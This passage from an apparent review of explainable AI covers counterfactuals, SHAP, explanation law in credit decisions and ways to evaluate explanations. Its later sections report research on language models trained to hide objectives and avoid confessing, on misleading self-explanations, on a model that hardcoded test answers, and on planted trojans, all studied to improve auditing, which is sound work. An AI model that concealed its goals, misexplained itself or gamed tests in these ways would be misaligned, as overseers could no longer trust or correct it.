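The distance d(x, x′) adds up the changes to each feature k, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median value. For a network, a program searches for the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). The first term penalises missing the wanted score y′, and the program raises λ until the miss is small enough.

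The 72 loan applications from the earlier example have a median income of 40,000 and a MAD of 10,000, so a rise of 5,000 counts as 0.5. Half the applications use each form. If form A is coded as 0 and form B as 1, the median and the MAD are both 0.5, so a change of form counts as 2.

| Change to her application | New score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 45,000 instead of 40,000 | 0 | Approved | 0.5 |
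| Form A instead of form B | 3 | Approved | 2 |

Both counterfactuals are true, but the one about income is the nearest by this measure, and it hides the fault. She would conclude that she earns too little, although the lender approves people who earn 25,000 and use the other form.

The ranking depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. If the lender doesn't divide by the MAD and measures income in single units of currency, the income change counts as 5,000 and the change of form as 1, so the change of form becomes the nearest explanation. If it measures income in tens of thousands, as the loan equation does, the income change is nearer again. And if fewer than half the applicants use form B, the MAD for the form is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the lender needs another rule.

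Wachter and colleagues ran into similar problems with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. A plain squared distance produced impossible answers, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6. The answers became sensible with the distance above and with race limited to its two recorded values. Only the exam score changed for the three white students whose results they print, but both the exam score and race changed for the two black students. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race, which nobody could have learned from the white students' explanations alone.

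They therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. The lender can't use the income explanation to show that the form didn't matter.

Selbst and Barocas think counterfactuals mostly serve the third purpose, helping people get a better result next time. In their view, this takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people it affects. In the loan example, the applicant could respond to one explanation by finding a better-paid job, or to the other by reapplying through form A. Either change would get her the loan, but the model would go on refusing other people for using form B.

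### What the law requires

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human step in, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

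Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it created no binding right, but the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have this right.

In that case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information didn't match the assessment behind the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice how much the agency had to disclose.

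The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. The Court said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

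A lender probably could not meet this standard with the sentence about an income of 45,000, because the Court also said that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. If her choice of form counts as personal data, a letter that mentions only income omits something she is entitled to know.

The GDPR may change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed a position on proposed amendments, which still had to be negotiated.

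Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already give such a right. The affected person can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This could help people whom the GDPR leaves out because a human made the final decision.

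It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, among the remedies, so a refused applicant could argue that she already has this right. A lender could reply that a right tied to high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems apply.

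In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant must send an *adverse action notice* under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. This duty doesn't depend on guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the rejection, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Selbst and Barocas report that the official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, and that lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

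They describe a scoring system from the law's early years that shows how little such a reason can convey. It gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had stayed a little longer, and 27 to those who had stayed between one and a half and about three and a half years. Applicants couldn't get 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. A notice that gave "length of residence" as the reason would have been accurate, but the applicant wouldn't have known whether to stay or move.

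| Law | Position in December 2026 | Mechanism | Reasons | Means to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | The procedure and principles, but not the full algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Duties for the systems it covers start in December 2027 | The AI system's role in the decision | The main elements of the decision | Not in this article |
| US adverse action notices | In force | No | The principal reasons | Not in the notice rules, though a related law lets people dispute errors in credit reports |

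None of these provisions requires the lender to describe the kind of mechanism a circuit researcher looks for, and none by itself requires the lender to repair the model.

### Who chooses the explanation

The lender decides which true explanation to send, and it would rather send the one about income than admit to the one about the form. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations fail in "adversarial contexts", where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Different methods, or the same method with different settings, can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, so the provider can look for a flattering one.

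SHAP gives the lender this sort of choice. It measures each feature against a comparison group, and in a model that simply adds its terms, a feature's SHAP value is the applicant's points for it minus the group's average. Here are the values for the refused applicant with two comparison groups:

| Comparison group | Income | Missed payments | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 applications | 0 | +4.5 | −2 |
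| The five form B applications that the model approves | −2.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

All of these SHAP values are correct. Her form is the only thing that counts against her when she is compared with all the applications, but her income is the only thing when she is compared with successful applicants who used the same form. The form's value is zero there because everyone in that group has the same penalty. A lender could defend the second comparison as more helpful, since it shows her what she would need to get a loan.

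A dishonest provider can go further, because many of the altered inputs that LIME and some versions of SHAP feed to the model look nothing like real applications. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that somebody can build a model that detects these inputs and treats them differently. A lender could use the form B penalty for real people and a blameless formula for everything else. LIME would then describe the blameless formula, which the model never used to decide anyone's loan.

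Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that the trouble isn't due to bad methods. They call an explanation informative if it lets the recipient rule out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the decision alone doesn't rule out. They prove that counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function (roughly, any smooth one), and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. If the lender's model could be that complicated, an applicant who hears that 45,000 would have been enough can't safely conclude that 46,000 would have been enough too.

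The same methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple, for example because its score can't change abruptly or because the tree has few levels. Günther and colleagues add that uninformative explanations may not matter much for debugging or exploring data, but do matter in legal settings, where people expect to rely on them. An engineer can treat a SHAP value as a hint and test it on the model immediately, but the applicant has only the letter and can't test what it says.

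### Audits, disclosure and readable models

One remedy is to let somebody independent test the model. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. An auditor who switches the form on all 72 applications will see 20 decisions change, without having to trust the lender's letters.

She does need access, which companies often resist by claiming their models are trade secrets. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice ruled out a blanket exemption for trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Access to the explanations alone may not be enough. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. For example, if the lender sent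 only letters about income, an auditor who read them one by one would find nothing false.

Regulators could also require lenders to disclose their explanation method, including the distance or comparison group, before anyone applies, so that lenders couldn't pick a new comparison for each awkward case. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. A rule that the lender must report the smallest sufficient change to each feature would reveal both income and the form, but with hundreds of inputs the list would be too long for most applicants. Manipulation is also possible with a fixed method, since other work cited by Günther and colleagues shows that developers can build a model and its harmless explanations together.

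In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed the more radical solution of no longer explaining unreadable models in high-stakes decisions and instead using *inherently interpretable* models, which people can read directly, like the loan equation. She argues that a post hoc explanation that always agreed with the original model would make the original unnecessary, while one that sometimes disagrees is wrong in those cases, and the recipient can't tell which they are. In her view, nobody should use an unreadable model for such a decision when a readable one performs as well.

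Researchers disagree about whether choosing a readable model means sacrificing accuracy. Rudin thinks this is largely a myth for data made up of meaningful columns, such as income and missed payments. Zerilli cites a study in which age and the number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as well as a US tool that used 137 variables. Doshi-Velez thinks complexity does improve accuracy in some domains, including images and sound. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, agree that interpretable models can be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, but they would rather openly accept lower accuracy than the "fool's gold" of explainable AI.

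Rudin's proposal makes it much harder to mislead anyone who has the model. With the equation, the applicant's lawyer could quickly see that the letter about income left out the form. But a lender can keep a readable model secret, and a readable model may still contain a fault, as the loan equation does. The lawyer would find the −4 but would still have to ask whether it was a fair measure of risk.

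Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. This record can help justify a rule that nobody finds intuitive by showing that the developers took care over it. The lender's record would show whether, before the model started refusing form B customers, anyone had asked why they defaulted more often.

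## How each goal measures success

An engineer succeeds by fixing the loan model, a scientist by working out how it computes a score, and an applicant by establishing that her refusal was unfair. Evidence that one of them has succeeded is not necessarily evidence that another has. Researchers would still like a common measure, because explanation methods produce heatmaps, video clips, decision trees and sentences, and it is hard to tell which are worth using without a shared way to score them.

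### Four tests of understanding

People usually call an explanation good if it helps somebody understand, so any way of scoring explanations assumes some answer to the question of what understanding is. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, identify the answers behind three existing kinds of score and add one of their own:

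| How researchers score an explanation | What they take understanding to be |
|---|---|
| Ratings of satisfaction and trust | Enough people feel that they understand |
| Fidelity and faithfulness | Having a simpler model that gives similar results |
| Tests of prediction | Being able to predict the outputs |
| Repair (the new proposal) | Being able to fix the mechanism when it breaks |

The earlier rule, that people with a clean payment record need an income of 45,000, is easy to follow, so most people would feel that they understood it. It is simpler than the loan model, matches every decision on form B applications with a clean record, and lets anyone predict those decisions. If researchers took their test cases from that group, the rule would do well on satisfaction, agreement and prediction. But an engineer who had only this rule wouldn't know that the form mattered, so she couldn't repair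 the model.

Rachum and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the slide deck that equated explaining with debugging. They consider repair a partial measure of success, like the others, and an easy one to apply.

### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, is for explanations of *reinforcement-learning agents*, programs that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Each run would have four steps:

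1. Researchers plant a malfunction in an agent.
2. They give the broken agent to an AI coding agent, along with one explanation method and its documentation.
3. The coding agent forms a theory of what is wrong, uses the method to test it, and repeats this as often as its budget allows before submitting a repair.
4. A separate program, which the coding agent can't alter, measures how well the repaired agent performs.

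In one planned test, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid, earning 10 for a large treasure and 1 for a small one, and losing 5 in a pit. The researchers would break it by training it with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A reward's value is multiplied by this factor once for each step the agent must wait. At 0.99, a large treasure five steps away is worth about 9.5. At 0.3 it is worth about 0.02, while a small treasure one step away is worth 0.3, so the agent goes for small treasures instead. Other malfunctions involve no mistake in the code, as when a data centre's cooling controller might learn in summer and then have to work in winter.

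The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair recovers:

repair score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P_post is the repaired agent's performance, P_broken is its performance before the repair, and P_clean is the performance of an agent that was never broken. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1. Rachum and colleagues would also report the score without these limits, since a bad repair can make performance worse. With invented numbers, if the clean agent earns 10, the broken one 4 and the repaired one 8.5, the score is 0.75.

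A good programmer might have managed much of this without help, so another coding agent gets the same malfunction but no explanation method. If its repaired agent earns 7, it scores 0.5, and the explanation method gets credit only for the extra 0.25. In another control, the "cheat oracle", the coding agent receives a plain description of the fault. If it still falls short of a perfect score, the remaining difficulty is in repairing the fault, not finding it.

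Rachum and colleagues expect different methods to help with different malfunctions, which would make a single ranking of methods misleading. They also predict that, for at least one malfunction, some method will make the coding agent perform worse than it would with no method, because it draws attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

These are still predictions. The August 2026 paper presents a design without results, and the follow-up paper with the pilot had not appeared by early December. The baseline may be hard to beat, since the coding agent can read the source code and may notice a discount factor of 0.3. The formula also requires a clean agent for comparison. The researchers have one only because they planted the fault themselves, so a lender that suspects a fault in its model would have no clean copy to compare it with.

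The benchmark would also record how many steps the coding agent takes, because a fault that affects few cases may take longer to find. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data of a film review classifier. The trained classifier was right on only 47.5% of test reviews with that word, about as good as guessing, but the fault affected fewer than 3.3% of reviews. Someone who read explanations for 20 randomly chosen reviews would have about an even chance of seeing none of the affected ones. Studies that show people only affected examples skip this search, so they make explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

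A good repair score doesn't prove that anyone understood the fault. Rachum and colleagues accept that a method might raise the score by "short-circuiting understanding rather than building it". *EvalRx* (2026) describes AI agents that diagnose and repair other models, and it reports repairs with a verified mechanism separately from those without one. On questions about charts, the agents raised a model's accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%, fixing 45 answers and breaking six, and their tests supported their explanation of the fault. They also found a repair for failures on an audio benchmark without establishing what had caused them, and EvalXRL's formula would count both repairs as successes.

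The reverse can happen too, when a change rescues a failed case without correcting the original mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a test in which a model diagnoses another AI agent's failed run by choosing one action to change, and the test then replays the run to see whether it succeeds. The change that rescues a run isn't always at the step where the failure began, just as an extra 5,000 of income would get the loan application approved without correcting the original mistake. When the test had models supervise agents as they worked, a small open-weight model prevented significantly more damage than a frontier model that was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards. So even within debugging, a high score on diagnosis may not mean that a model is good at prevention.

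### What an explanation is worth to someone with a decision to make

A more general measure doesn't assume that the reader wants to repair anything. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves somebody's decisions. To use their measure, a researcher must specify:

- the *actions* a that the person can choose between;
- the *states* s that the world might be in, and how probable each one is;
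- the *utility* u(a, s), a score for taking action a when the state is s;
- the *signal* V, meaning the information that the person sees before choosing.

For a doctor considering a biopsy, the state is whether the patient has the disease. Guo and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 to a biopsy that doesn't, and a value in between to not doing a biopsy.

Without a signal, the doctor can do no better than choose the action with the highest average utility and take it every time. With a signal, she can revise the probabilities for each patient and choose accordingly:

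R_∅ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

R_V = E_v[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

E is a probability-weighted average. The value of the signal is R_V − R_∅. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, and assigning a utility of 0.5 to leaving the patient alone, Guo and colleagues estimate that ideal use of the patient's information is worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R_∅. If this value had been close to zero, even a perfect explanation could not have helped much, so there would have been little point in testing explanations on that decision.

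### Why an ideal reasoner would learn nothing

Guo and colleagues then prove a result, assuming that a perfect reasoner already has the model's input x and its prediction ŷ, and that a fixed procedure computes the explanation z from x and ŷ alone.

1. She can work out z for herself, so seeing it doesn't surprise her.
2. It therefore leaves her probabilities as they were: p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).
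3. If the probabilities are the same, so is the best action.
4. Her expected utility doesn't change, so R with x, ŷ and z equals R with x and ŷ.

By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who has all of the model's inputs and knows how they relate to the state. In principle, anyone who sees the number 391 has enough information to work out that it is 17 × 23, but most people would still find it useful to be told.

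An explanation of this kind can therefore help people only because they have limited time, attention or skill. Guo and colleagues describe readers who get a blurred version of the information in the input, and readers who know the probabilities but choose badly. An explanation might help both. But a reader who has no idea how the inputs relate to the state has no basis for judging the explanation. She needs something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

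The measure also helps interpret experiments with people. In a study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by about 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it isn't clear how much the content of the heatmaps contributed. In another study, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, and the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Those explanations contained very little relevant information that people's own judgements lacked. Small effects are common in this research. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

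### When the reader doesn't have the model

The proof requires that x and ŷ alone determine the explanation, but a feature attribution for the loan also depends on the model's weights. That dependence doesn't matter if the reader knows which model the lender uses and is unsure about something else, such as whether the applicant would repay. But in debugging, the reader is often unsure about the model itself. Two models can reject the same application for different reasons, and an attribution that differs between them is informative even to a perfect reasoner.

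Guo and colleagues' own auditing experiment seems to be a case of this. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then asked a third language model, the auditor, which of the two had continued a piece of text. The auditor was 4 percentage points more accurate when it was also given descriptions of the five most important sparse-autoencoder features, but no more accurate when it was given only one. Both models could produce the same continuation with different internal activity, so the features may contain information that the text doesn't.

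The refused loan shows how much depends on the decision. Suppose that all anyone outside the lender knows is that it uses one of four models, each equally likely. They share the weights for income and missed payments, and all of them refuse the applicant:

| Model | Penalty for form B | Constant | Her score | Extra income she needs | Would form A have got her the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
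| 1 (the real one) | 4 | +1 | −1 | 5,000 | Yes |
| 2 | None | −3 | −1 | 5,000 | No |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | −5 | 25,000 | No |
| 4 | None | −7 | −5 | 25,000 | No |

The lender could send an income letter, giving the amount of extra income she needs, or a form letter, giving the number of points she lost for using form B. Under the real model, the income letter would read "raise your income by 5,000" and the form letter would read "form B lowered your score by 4". In each decision below, the right choice has a utility of 1 and any wrong one 0. The last three columns give R_V − R_∅, averaged over the letters' contents under each of the four models.

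| Decision | R_∅ | Income letter | Form letter | Both letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting approved: earn 5,000 more and reapply through form B, or try another lender | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Removing the fault: delete a penalty for the form, or look elsewhere | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judging fairness: decide whether the form cost her the loan | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Understanding the model: say which of the four it is | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

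The income letter is best for getting approved because it shows whether 5,000 is enough. It doesn't help remove the fault, because models 1 and 2 would produce the same letter even though only model 1 has a penalty.

The reader needs both letters to judge fairness. Only model 1 refuses the applicant because of the form, so a reader who always answers "no" is right three times out of four. If the form letter reports a penalty, the model could be 1 or 3, and the reader can only guess. If it reports no penalty, the answer is "no", which she would have said anyway. Her average stays at 0.75 until she also learns how far the applicant fell short.

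Small changes to the question can change these rankings. If any penalty for the form counts as unfair, even one that didn't decide the case, the form letter alone is worth 0.50 for judging fairness. Or suppose the applicant can reapply through form A, earn 5,000 more, do both, or try another lender. The right choice is the easiest way to get this loan, or another lender if nothing would get it. That means form A under model 1, the extra income under model 2, both under model 3, and another lender under model 4, so each letter is worth 0.25 to her.

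An explanation's value also depends on what the reader already has. A perfect reasoner with the lender's weights would learn nothing from the form letter, though a real engineer with a large network might learn a lot. The weights don't show the marketing campaign behind the penalty, so the engineer can't learn about it from any explanation computed from the weights and the application.

The formula also doesn't specify the utility. Guo and colleagues suggest scoring a debugged model by its accuracy on new test data. If the lender's test data came from the same campaign, deleting the penalty would probably lower the score, and the repair would count as a mistake. All three goals can therefore use the formula R_V − R_∅, but for each one somebody still has to decide what the reader is trying to achieve and choose a utility that measures it.

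### Concreteness and validation

A 2026 proposal would judge research by what people can do with it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call a piece of interpretability work *actionable* if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action, in their sense, is a decision that people wouldn't have made without the insight. They grade work on two criteria:

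- *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action. "This could inform lending policy" is vague, while "delete the form B term and leave the other weights alone" is concrete.
- *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action works. The lender could make the change and then check that switching the form no longer alters any decision.

Orgad and colleagues consider exploratory work essential and don't ask all research to score highly. Their example is early research on circuits, which recommended no specific action but let others build on it. They also use different criteria for different goals rather than reducing success to one number. Someone who changes a model should compare the result with simpler methods such as prompting, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. For explanations that help people use a model, the main question is whether those people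 do their own work better. A faithful explanation can fail this test if nobody can follow it. In policy, they would ask whether a method makes audits and other kinds of oversight feasible.

"Actionable" already had another meaning in research on explanations for people affected by a decision, where an explanation is actionable if it helps them get a different result next time. Orgad and colleagues give the example of raising one's income to get a loan. In *Position*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) apply the word to definitions, and want a definition of interpretability that leads to conditions researchers can test.

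In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects that the proposal leaves too much unspecified. "Detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe a dozen different tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how common toxic training is and how the researchers score mistakes. Without these details, a poor result might mean that the method failed, the task was too hard, or participants were aiming at a different score from the one the researchers used. Hullman also suggests asking people both what they would do and how probable they think each state is. This would show whether they missed the information in an explanation or understood it and then chose badly.

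The loan example partly supports her objection. The lender could send the income letter to a thousand refused applicants and show that more of them got loans when they reapplied. That action would be concrete and well validated, but the penalty for form B would still be in the model.

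## Whether explanations help to find faults

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what the fault is, so they can count how often an explanation leads somebody to it. Early experiments used image classifiers, and more recent ones use language models with hidden behaviours. The results range from large improvements to none. Much of the difference seems to come from whether the user of the explanation was a person or an AI system, what the user already suspected, and how much the user could have found without the explanation.

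### Faults planted in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a spurious correlation by pasting every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained classifier was 97% accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. They also trained a classifier with 10% of the labels swapped, reset some of the weights in a trained network, and gave networks images unlike their training images.

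Heatmaps from 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, revealed the background fault. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a reference map of the background's influence. Against a stricter reference, with all the weight on the background, thirteen of the methods scored 0.44 to 0.70 and the other two scored less than 0.08. The heatmaps hardly revealed the swapped labels, since a mislabelled image's heatmap looked much the same whether the model had trained on the wrong label or the right one. This makes sense because a heatmap shows where in an image the model found its evidence, and the label is not part of the image.

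Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers of dog breeds. The testers saw images, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. These are the median ratings with three related heatmap methods:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
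|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with swapped labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model with swapped labels most firmly, but overwhelmingly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Most testers said that the heatmap for the model that had learned the backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. When the heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that people relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. A loan officer can't tell by looking at an application that a refusal is wrong, so she might have to rely on the explanation much more.

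The researchers who compared the heatmaps knew that the fault was in the background. Adebayo and other colleagues removed this advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The methods they tested were ineffective when the reader didn't know the spurious signal in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes highlighted a spurious signal that the model didn't use. In the same year, Denain and Steinhardt found in *Auditing Visualizations* that visualisations of a starkly abnormal model look different from those of normal models, but the methods did poorly on subtler faults.

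Casper's thesis *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tested 16 attribution methods on images containing *trojans*, hidden triggers planted to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the methods were no better at identifying a trigger than an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image without using the model. A heatmap that seems to reveal a trojan may therefore only be tracing a conspicuous shape.

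An engineer who doesn't suspect a trojan probably has no images that contain its trigger. Casper therefore also tested methods that generate new images to show what a network responds to. These were more useful, but no method helped people pick the right trigger from eight options more than half the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the methods could still have helped substantially.

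Rachum and colleagues describe an older study with a much better result. Olson and colleagues (2021) hid the position of the player's ship from a program that played the video game Space Invaders. Showing non-experts altered game screens, a kind of counterfactual explanation, raised the share who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. The flaw was easy to describe once noticed, and more than half found it without help.

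### People who rely on a model's advice

People may need to notice when a model's output is wrong, even though most who see it are not looking for faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. All participants got the same predictions, but some also saw the formula behind them. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

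This complicates the case for readable models in high-stakes decisions. The applicant's lawyer could find the −4 in the loan equation because she would be looking for something to challenge. A loan officer who sees the same equation beside every application might check the sum without asking whether the form belongs in the equation.

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant benefit from explanations on average. Most of the decisions it covered involved advice on a single case rather than a search for a fault in the model, so it doesn't rule out a large benefit for someone investigating a known failure.

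### Hidden behaviours in language models

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden motive involving *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these and to conceal that it was doing so.

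Three of four teams of human investigators found the hidden motive. The unsuccessful team could only chat with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This result can't show how much the weights helped, because a team could make a lot of progress by searching the training data for the documents.

In a follow-up, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that sparse autoencoders may mainly be a complicated way of searching for incriminating data.

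A single model is also a narrow test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger form of training. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

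With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used another language model to write many varied document openings, which the audited model then continued. A similar tool that had the audited model write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2%, and one that had it continue an answer the tool had started reached 51.6%.

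Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did less well. On models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger protection, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. A steering vector meant to make the models more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

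One case from the benchmark shows why interpretability tools should be compared with more than chat alone. In one group of models, the agent found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two tools that don't use the model's internals led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a *tool-to-agent gap*: a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. They give three reasons:

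- Agents often didn't use a helpful tool. When they had the plain version of the document-continuing tool, they never used it in two thirds of runs.
- Some tools distracted them. Agents that read summaries from an automated auditing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many spent those questions on ideas from the summaries.
- Agents didn't always see what the evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

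The gap depends on the reader as well as the tool, so a more capable agent might do better. But developers can't show that a tool is useful just by checking that its output contains the answer.

The document-continuing tool's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. In models trained on documents, it found 86.6% of the behaviours when the models had the weaker protection and 82.6% when they had the stronger. In models trained on demonstrations with the stronger protection, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one that developed a bad behaviour on its own.

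### When the model explains itself

An interpretability tool may appear to work when it reveals only what the investigator could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding what each model would say about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden yes-or-no rules, each depending on one to four of ten labelled facts, for example about a car that somebody might buy. A third learned to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a confident explanation that named the wrong facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

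An investigating agent saw ten random cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and then had to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. These are the average percentages it got right:

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Model gives no explanation | Model explains correctly | Model misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
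| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| A traced circuit | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradient attribution measures how much the decision responds to small changes in the network's representation of each fact, and relevance patching is a refinement of it. Both helped by a few points. Asking the model to explain itself worked best if the explanation was correct, but was slightly worse than using no tool if the explanation was misleading. Each figure is uncertain by about two points either way, so the other tools made no clear difference.

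The loan model shows why gradients have an advantage here. Suppose a colleague who doesn't know about form B sees ten random decisions from the 72 applications. On average, five will have come through each form, with about two approvals through form A and fewer than one through form B, a difference that could easily be chance. The ten have only about a one-in-six chance of including two applications that differ only in the form and have different outcomes. A gradient would show her the −4 on every application. A tool that only reported which form the applicant used wouldn't show her whether the form affected the decision.

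Zhong and colleagues found the same distinction when they measured what made the tools' scores vary. For relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for over half of the variation. For the logit lens, a tool that turns a network's intermediate activity into predicted words, it accounted for about 2%. Another 47% came from differences between individual facts, so the logit lens's scores mostly reflected the question rather than how the model decided.

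They also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

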